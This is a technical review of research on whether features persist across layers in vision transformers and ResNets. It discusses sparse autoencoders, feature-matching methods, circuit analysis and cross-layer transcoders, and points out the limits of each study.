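The effect of the shared block also depends on the step. When Byra and colleagues stopped the network early, accuracy was low until about the sixth step and then rose sharply. The attention heads located the object best around the middle steps and got worse while accuracy was still rising. Images generated to activate a single MLP neuron showed simple textures at early steps and more structured patterns at later ones. The neuron's weights were the same at every step, but its input had changed.

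An experiment that removed parts of the weight matrices confirmed this. It split each matrix into independent directions and removed 60% of those in the matrix that computes the attention values. Accuracy was about 54% when the directions to keep were chosen separately for each step, and about 23% when the same ones were kept at every step. Using the directions chosen for one step at a different step also did more harm than using them at the right one. Different steps therefore depend on different parts of the same block.

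When Byra and colleagues gave the block a learned vector identifying each step, accuracy rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%. The changing state of the tokens seems to provide all the information the block needs about which step it is on.

### Do ResNets repeat a computation too?

There is less evidence for ResNets. They tolerate losing layers, but Jastrzębski and colleagues found that naively sharing residual layers made the activations explode and led to overfitting, even though sharing reduces the number of weights. Simple existing methods reduced the problem.

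ViTs may be less prone to such explosions because they normalise each vector before it enters a branch, so a longer vector doesn't automatically produce a longer update. The difficulty of training a shared ResNet block therefore doesn't prove that the blocks of an ordinary ResNet perform more varied computations than those of a ViT.

A fair comparison would train a Raptor-like substitute for a ResNet and repeat the swap test, which none of these studies did. Changes in width and resolution prevent stages from sharing one block, but the test could be run within the third stage of a ResNet-152, where nearly all of the 36 blocks have the same input and output shapes. If replacing a block with a copy of another from the same phase were harmless there too, shared computation within phases would be a general property of deep residual networks and couldn't explain why ViTs are more uniform.

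### Repeated blocks and single features

Even if a phase repeats one computation exactly, it may not keep its features. If a shared block turned every feature's direction by 15 degrees each time, consecutive outputs would have a cosine similarity of 0.97. After six applications, though, each feature would have turned 90 degrees, and a fixed readout for fur would no longer detect it.

If DINOv2 removes a feature representing fur in block 5, a perfect Raptor must also remove it at its fifth step, so a good match is equally compatible with DINOv2 keeping features and overwriting them. An imperfect match is even harder to interpret. Raptor is trained to minimise squared error, and missing a low-variance feature adds little to that error, so Raptor may omit such a feature even if DINOv2 carries it through every block.

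Jacobs and colleagues come closest to measuring persistence. They fit a single linear map to the average direction of each type of token as it moves through the network, and keep ten components of the map. A component with a factor of 1 stays the same at every block, while one with a factor of 0.98 shrinks to about 45% of its original size over 40 blocks. The factors they found were just below 1, and closest to 1 for the CLS token. Some broad directions therefore seem to last, but ten components fitted to averaged tokens can't show what happens to a feature such as fur on a single patch.

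## What do methods that follow single features across layers find?

To follow a feature such as fur from block to block, researchers need a list of candidate features for each layer. Most now get one from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For a token's vector x, an SAE computes

z = ReLU(A(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

where A, D, b and c are learned, x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and z holds one value per unit, or candidate feature, with nearly all of them at zero. A unit has an activation profile, which lists its values over a set of images, and a direction, the column of D that it adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

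### How can one match features between layers?

Järve and colleagues combine the first two methods in the table into one score. Other researchers compare units' directions or remove a unit and see which later units weaken.

| Method | What counts as a match | What it can miss or mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Apply one layer's SAE to another layer | The unit ranks the images similarly in both layers | Misses features that moved to a new direction |
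| Train an SAE on each layer and compare profiles | A unit in the other layer ranks the images similarly | Misses features that either SAE failed to learn or divided among several units |
| Train an SAE on each layer and compare directions | A unit in the other layer has nearly the same direction | Misses all of the above |
| Remove a unit and run the remaining blocks | A later unit loses activation | Can mistake a new feature built from the old one for a surviving copy |

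Two units' activation profiles can also match just because the same images activate both. In the SAEs of Järve and colleagues, about 32 of 960 units are active per image, so a typical unit is active on about 3% of images and zero on the rest. The zeros all tie, so the rank correlation between two units depends almost entirely on which images activate them. If two units are active on the same 3% of images, their correlation is above 0.99 even if their activation strengths on those images are unrelated. Järve and colleagues acknowledge that ties at zero can affect their score.

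Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, compared SAE weights in Gemma 2, a language model, without input data. They searched for the one-to-one pairing of two layers' units that minimises the squared distance between the paired units' weights. Before matching, they rescaled each unit by its activation threshold, because residual stream vectors grow with depth and the thresholds grow with them.

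A second language model then judged whether the written descriptions of paired units meant the same thing. Agreement declined as the layers got farther apart but remained substantial for about five layers. In roughly the first ten of the 26 layers, almost no pairs had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in how many units the early SAEs activate at once. One-to-one pairing also matches every unit to another, even if the other layer has no counterpart, and a feature that splits in two can be matched to only one of the resulting features.

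They also used the pairing to skip a layer. They passed each unit's value to its partner in the next layer's SAE and reconstructed the stream from there. From the tenth layer on, this barely worsened the model's predictions. But reconstructing the stream with the earlier layer's own SAE worked about as well, so the test doesn't show that the pairing captures what the skipped layer would have changed.

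### Features during the training of a small ViT

Järve and colleagues trained a ViT-Tiny with 12 blocks and 192 numbers per vector on ImageNet for 300 epochs, reaching an accuracy of 72.6%. They fitted SAEs to its CLS token at every layer and many points in training. Each unit then has a grid of scores that shows how well it matches every layer at every sampled epoch. They summarise the grid in four steps:

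1. Discard every score below half of the unit's best score outside its own cell.
2. In each epoch, give each remaining layer a weight proportional to e^S, where S is its score, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Take the weighted mean of the layer numbers as the feature's centre and their weighted standard deviation as its spread.
4. Compute localisation as 1 minus the entropy of the weights divided by log 12. It is 1 if a single layer has all the weight and 0 if all 12 layers share it equally.

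Järve and colleagues call a feature "spread" if its average localisation is below 0.5, which happens if four or more layers share the weight equally. A feature is "stable" if its centre moves by less than half a layer and at least 70% of its weight over time stays within one layer of its main position. It "migrates" if it isn't spread and its centre moves by more than one layer.

The weights e^S differ little between the layers that pass the cut-off, so these measures mostly reflect which layers pass. The cut-off is relative to each unit's scores. If a unit's best match in another layer scores only 0.2, the unit counts as present in every layer where it scores above 0.1. A long lifetime or a wide spread can therefore come from weak matches.

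Järve and colleagues found that few features migrated to deeper layers, at most 4% for any layer and epoch from which they took features. Migration to earlier layers was more common, mostly early in training, with an average drift of up to about 2.5 layers. More of the features in deeper layers became stable, and they did so sooner. Features also became more specialised. Among the units compared at four points in training, the share that responded mainly to one class rose from 8% at epoch 1 to 33% at epoch 300.

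This drift happens over the course of training, not while a single picture passes through the network. If a feature is easiest to detect in layer 6 at epoch 20 and in layer 4 at epoch 200, training has changed where the network computes it. This does not show whether layer 8 still contains what layer 4 computed. The long lifetimes that Järve and colleagues report for early-layer features are also measured in epochs.

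Spread is a closer measure of persistence, because it compares layers at the same point in training. The average spread of features taken from the first layer grew during training. Järve and colleagues suggest this may be because skip connections have more effect on deeper layers. Growing spread can also look like migration. If a feature is detectable in layers 6 to 8 at first and in layers 2 to 8 later, its centre moves from 7 to 5 although it hasn't left any layer. Some of the average drift towards earlier layers may therefore come from features spreading to more layers.

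Järve and colleagues also computed CKA between layer 8 at epoch 1 and every other layer and epoch. The CKA values followed one general trend, while individual features from the same layer and epoch had very different patterns. They selected those features for their diversity, so the examples show that CKA can miss such differences but not how often it does.

Their method follows only the CLS token, so it can't detect features that stay in the patch tokens, such as an edge or a patch of fur. They studied only supervised training and didn't repeat it from different random seeds. They also stopped training the SAEs before full convergence. Reconstruction was worse in deeper layers and later in training, so a missing match there may be due to the SAE.

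To extend their results to larger ViTs, Järve and colleagues cite an earlier finding that ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base have similar representations under CKA. This is weak support because, as they rightly argue in the same paper, high CKA doesn't imply shared features.

### Circuits through three trained ViTs

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied all tokens in three trained Base-size ViTs: a supervised one, DINOv2, and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. Early features mostly respond to colours and lines, and later ones to objects and their parts. One feature in layer 5, for example, detects the foreheads of various animals.

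Later layers may still carry colour information even though the SAE features shift from colours to objects. An SAE has a limited number of units and is trained to reduce reconstruction error, so it can leave out a colour feature that has become small compared with the rest of the stream. Information about position, by comparison, can evidently last even if the units that carry it change. Position features in early layers mark particular rows, columns or patches, while those in deeper layers mark vaguer regions, but together they still cover the whole picture.

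To connect features across layers, Kim and colleagues replace the stream at each layer with its SAE features plus an error term for whatever the SAE missed. They estimate the importance of a link from an earlier feature u to a later feature d as

I(u → d) = ∂m/∂d × ∂d/∂u × (u − u′)

where m is the score for the target class minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the median value of u over the dataset. The product approximates how much m would change through d if u were set to its median. Working backwards from the last layer, they keep the features with the strongest links to those already chosen. The result is a circuit.

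Faithfulness measures how much of the class score a circuit reproduces:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(no features)) / (m(all features) − m(no features))

Kim and colleagues compute this for circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, and report the area under the resulting curve. The 94% in the table below therefore summarizes results across all these sizes, and a particular small circuit may do better or worse.

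| Measure | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Faithfulness, random circuits | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Causality | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Causality, random circuits | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

A circuit can be faithful even if its internal links are wrong, because faithfulness depends only on the final class score. Kim and colleagues therefore also measure causality by removing the circuit's features at one layer and recording the fraction by which its features in later layers weaken, again summarised over circuit sizes. In the supervised ViT, later features lost a little over half of their activation on average, compared with about a third in random circuits. The selected links are better than chance, but much of the later features' activation must come from other sources, such as features outside the circuit or the error term.

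A causal link between features in two layers also doesn't show whether the later layer keeps the earlier feature or uses it to build another. In one circuit, features for graffiti, containers and wheels in layer 9 feed a "freight car" feature in layer 10. Removing them would weaken the freight-car feature, even though it isn't a surviving copy of the graffiti feature.

One small analysis tries to separate the two. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit starts with green colour features in layers 0 to 5. A feature for round shapes appears by layer 6, and one specific to Granny Smith apples appears in layer 9 and remains until the end. Kim and colleagues took each feature in this circuit and found the feature in the next layer with the most similar direction. That feature was always in the circuit too. The strongest links also joined the most similar features, except between layers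 0 and 1, 3 and 4, and 8 and 9.

They read this as evidence that the skip connections preserve features, which is plausible for a feature such as the one for Granny Smith apples in the last layers. But the most similar feature may not be very similar. For one feature in layer 4, the closest direction in layer 3 had a cosine similarity of only 0.68, an angle of about 47 degrees. The analysis also covers only one circuit, with three features per layer chosen for their effect on the class, so the feature for green may still be in the residual stream after it has dropped out of the circuit.

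### Which earlier layers help to predict a later MLP?

SAEs describe what is in the residual stream, but not which block put it there. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, addressed this with cross-layer transcoders, which imitate a ViT's MLPs. At each layer i, the transcoder turns the MLP's input into a sparse code zᵢ. It then predicts the output of the MLP in layer j from that layer's code and all earlier ones:

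ŷⱼ = Σ zᵢWᵢⱼ, summed over all layers i up to j

Each source layer's score, its share of the prediction, is the dot product of its term with ŷⱼ, divided by ‖ŷⱼ‖². The scores for one target layer add up to 1.

In CLIP ViT-B/16, most of the prediction for patch tokens came from the MLP's own layer. The prediction for the CLS token drew on many earlier layers, several of which scored at least as high as the target layer. Even for patch tokens, the first layer contributed somewhat at every depth. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest this may mean that low-level features such as edges and textures persist.

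The score would be just as high if a later MLP erased an early feature. For example, if the code from layer 3 contains a feature for fur and the MLP in layer 9 removes it by writing its negative, the layer 3 code predicts that output perfectly and gets full credit. One could detect this by checking whether a unit writes in the same direction at both layers or in opposite ones. The first layer's credit could also have a simpler explanation, since the prediction formula has no constant term and units that are active on nearly every image may be supplying the average MLP output.

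Chatzoudis and colleagues then put the imitation MLPs into the network. The table shows how accurately CLIP ViT-B/32 classified images by matching them with class names.

| MLPs replaced | Tokens affected | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.7% | 80.4% |
| All 12 | CLS only | 61.7% | 80.9% |
| Last five | All | 62.1% | 80.4% |
| All 12 | All | 51.1% | 68.9% |
| All 12, with each code used only in its own layer | All | 53.9% | 70.1% |

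The replacement fails when it includes the patch tokens in early layers, where small errors build up through later blocks. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence on persistence, since edges and textures should first appear in those tokens. The replacement worked better in ViT-B/16, where accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 84.3% to 80.9% with all MLPs replaced for all tokens.

The success with the CLS token is hard to judge without a test that removes the token's MLP outputs altogether, because attention still works normally there and can bring in information from intact patch tokens. The version without links between layers (last row of the table) also did slightly better, so the accuracy is not evidence that the links match real ones.

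Another test supports the scores within the transcoder. When Chatzoudis and colleagues dropped the highest-scoring source layer from the prediction of the last MLP's output, ImageNet-100 accuracy fell from 80.5% to 74.9%. When they kept only the four highest-scoring layers, accuracy was 80.6%. But the transcoder doesn't model attention, so it can't trace a feature that attention moves from a patch token to the CLS token.

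### Are early features carried to the end?

Järve and colleagues quote a 2021 prediction by Yun and colleagues that a vital feature from the early layers of BERT, a language transformer, won't disappear. The skip connections would carry it to the end "with gradually decayed weight" as many more features join it.

This decay can happen even if no branch changes the feature. Suppose the stream contains 100 unrelated features, each of size 1, after an early block and 400 at the end. A typical vector's length then doubles from 10 to 20. In a ViT, each branch normalises the vector before using it, so an early feature counts half as much at the end, even though its value in the stream is the same.

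Järve and colleagues see their long-lived early features as consistent with this conjecture. But those features persist over many epochs, while the conjecture is about features persisting across many layers. The growing spread of first-layer features is more relevant, although it doesn't show that features reach the last layer.

Language models offer a more direct test. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for SAE units in neighbouring layers whose directions had a cosine of at least 0.3, a lenient criterion that allows an angle of up to 73 degrees. Even so, only 13.2% of the units in GPT-2 Small's first layer had a match in the second. From the second layer to the third, 84.0% had a match, and 60–70% of features persisted at each later step.

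Moderate losses add up over several steps. If 65% of features survived each step and the losses were independent, about 12% would remain after five steps and 1% after ten. In Gemma 2 2B, however, fewer than 5% of features changed at each later step, after large losses at the first two. A 5% loss per step would leave about 60% after ten steps. Losses may also fall mostly on short-lived features, so more of the others could survive than these figures suggest.

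The sharp break at the start counts against a general claim that early features keep their directions to the end. But the conjecture covers only "vital" features, and without an independent way to identify them, one can dismiss any lost feature as not vital. Cho and colleagues found that units for a single word persisted more strongly than units with mixed meanings. They link the break to the first layer encoding each word's identity before attention mixes in context. A ViT's patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so its early features may behave differently. None of the studies discussed here ran the same test on a ViT's patch tokens or checked whether features are lost mainly at the boundaries between phases.

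### Splitting, instability and missing features

All of these results depend on the SAEs finding the features that the network uses. Järve and colleagues warn that SAE units can mix several features, split one feature into related parts, or change from one training run to the next.

When a feature splits into several features in the next layer, a search for the best single match can make it look as if most of the feature has disappeared. Suppose one layer's SAE has a unit for terriers that is active on 3% of images, and the next layer's SAE instead has ten units, one for each of ten equally common terrier breeds. The sum of the ten units picks out exactly the same images as the old unit, but the rank correlation between the old unit and any one of the new ones is only about 0.31.

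Unstable SAE training can also make features seem to disappear between layers. If two SAEs trained on the same layer from different seeds match on only 70% of their units, a 60% match between neighbouring layers is close to the most one could expect. A study of persistence should report this same-layer baseline. Järve and colleagues accept that stronger claims would need several seeds.

The type of SAE also affects how important a feature seems. Cho and colleagues deleted units that respond to one word and measured the language model's score for that word. The score fell in 178 of 208 tests, each on one layer of one combination of model and SAE. With one family of SAEs, LlamaScope, the word still recovered to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time. With two other families, the units were much harder to replace. Cho and colleagues suspect this is because the SAEs were trained differently.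 Removing a unit can therefore seem harmless because of the SAE used, even when the network relies on the property that the unit represents.

Finally, SAEs leave part of each vector unexplained. Kim and colleagues accepted SAEs with a squared error of up to 15% of the input's squared length, so the unexplained part could contain many small features. In the Granny Smith circuit, this error seems to have played a significant role between layers 0 and 1 and between layers 8 and 9, two of the three places where the strongest link didn't join the most similar features.

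### What is known about ResNets?

Researchers tracking features in ResNets have mostly followed channels instead of SAE units. *Visualizing Residual Networks* (Chu, Yang and Tadinada, 2017) concluded from visualisations and other tests that skip connections make layers refine features.

*Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024) uses a mix ratio for each channel to describe what happens when a block adds its branch output to that channel. When the ratio is near 1, the sum mixes the feature from the skip connection with the one from the branch. Above 1, the feature from the skip connection mostly passes through, and below 1, the branch overwrites it. In channels with a ratio above 1, the branch seems to have smaller weights, so its output changes the input very little.

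A branch can overwrite a channel by cancelling the old feature or by adding a much larger signal. If the old feature has a variance of 1 and the branch adds an unrelated signal with a variance of 25, the sum's correlation with the old feature is only 0.20. The sum still contains the old value, so a later layer could recover it if other channels carried the branch's signal. Cancelling would remove it from the channel. The ResNet18 study tested for cancelling by checking whether the branch's output falls as the input rises. One block showed signs of cancelling, but the results conflicted overall, and the paper suggests that the network may rely more on large weights.

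A follow-up, *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025), generates images that most strongly activate a channel at the block's input, at the end of its branch and after the addition, so that what the channel responds to at each point can be compared. But a feature that a block overwrites in one channel may survive along a direction that uses many other channels.

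Convolutional networks and ViTs seem to build some features in similar ways. Kim and colleagues found that the supervised ViT combines contrasts into lines and lines into curves. Earlier researchers had found much the same in InceptionV1, a convolutional network without skip connections. This similarity is in how features form, and doesn't show how long they last.

None of these studies applies the same feature-level method to both a ViT and a ResNet, so they don't test whether ViTs keep more features than ResNets. A matched study would train both networks on the same data and fit SAEs with similar reconstruction error to their block outputs. It would compare features by their activations across the same images, because directions in different ResNet stages have no common coordinates. Although the two networks have different spatial grids, the study could use each feature's highest activation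 anywhere in an image as its value for that image. Each score between layers would need to be compared with the score between two SAEs trained on the same layer, since SAEs might be less stable in one architecture than in the other.
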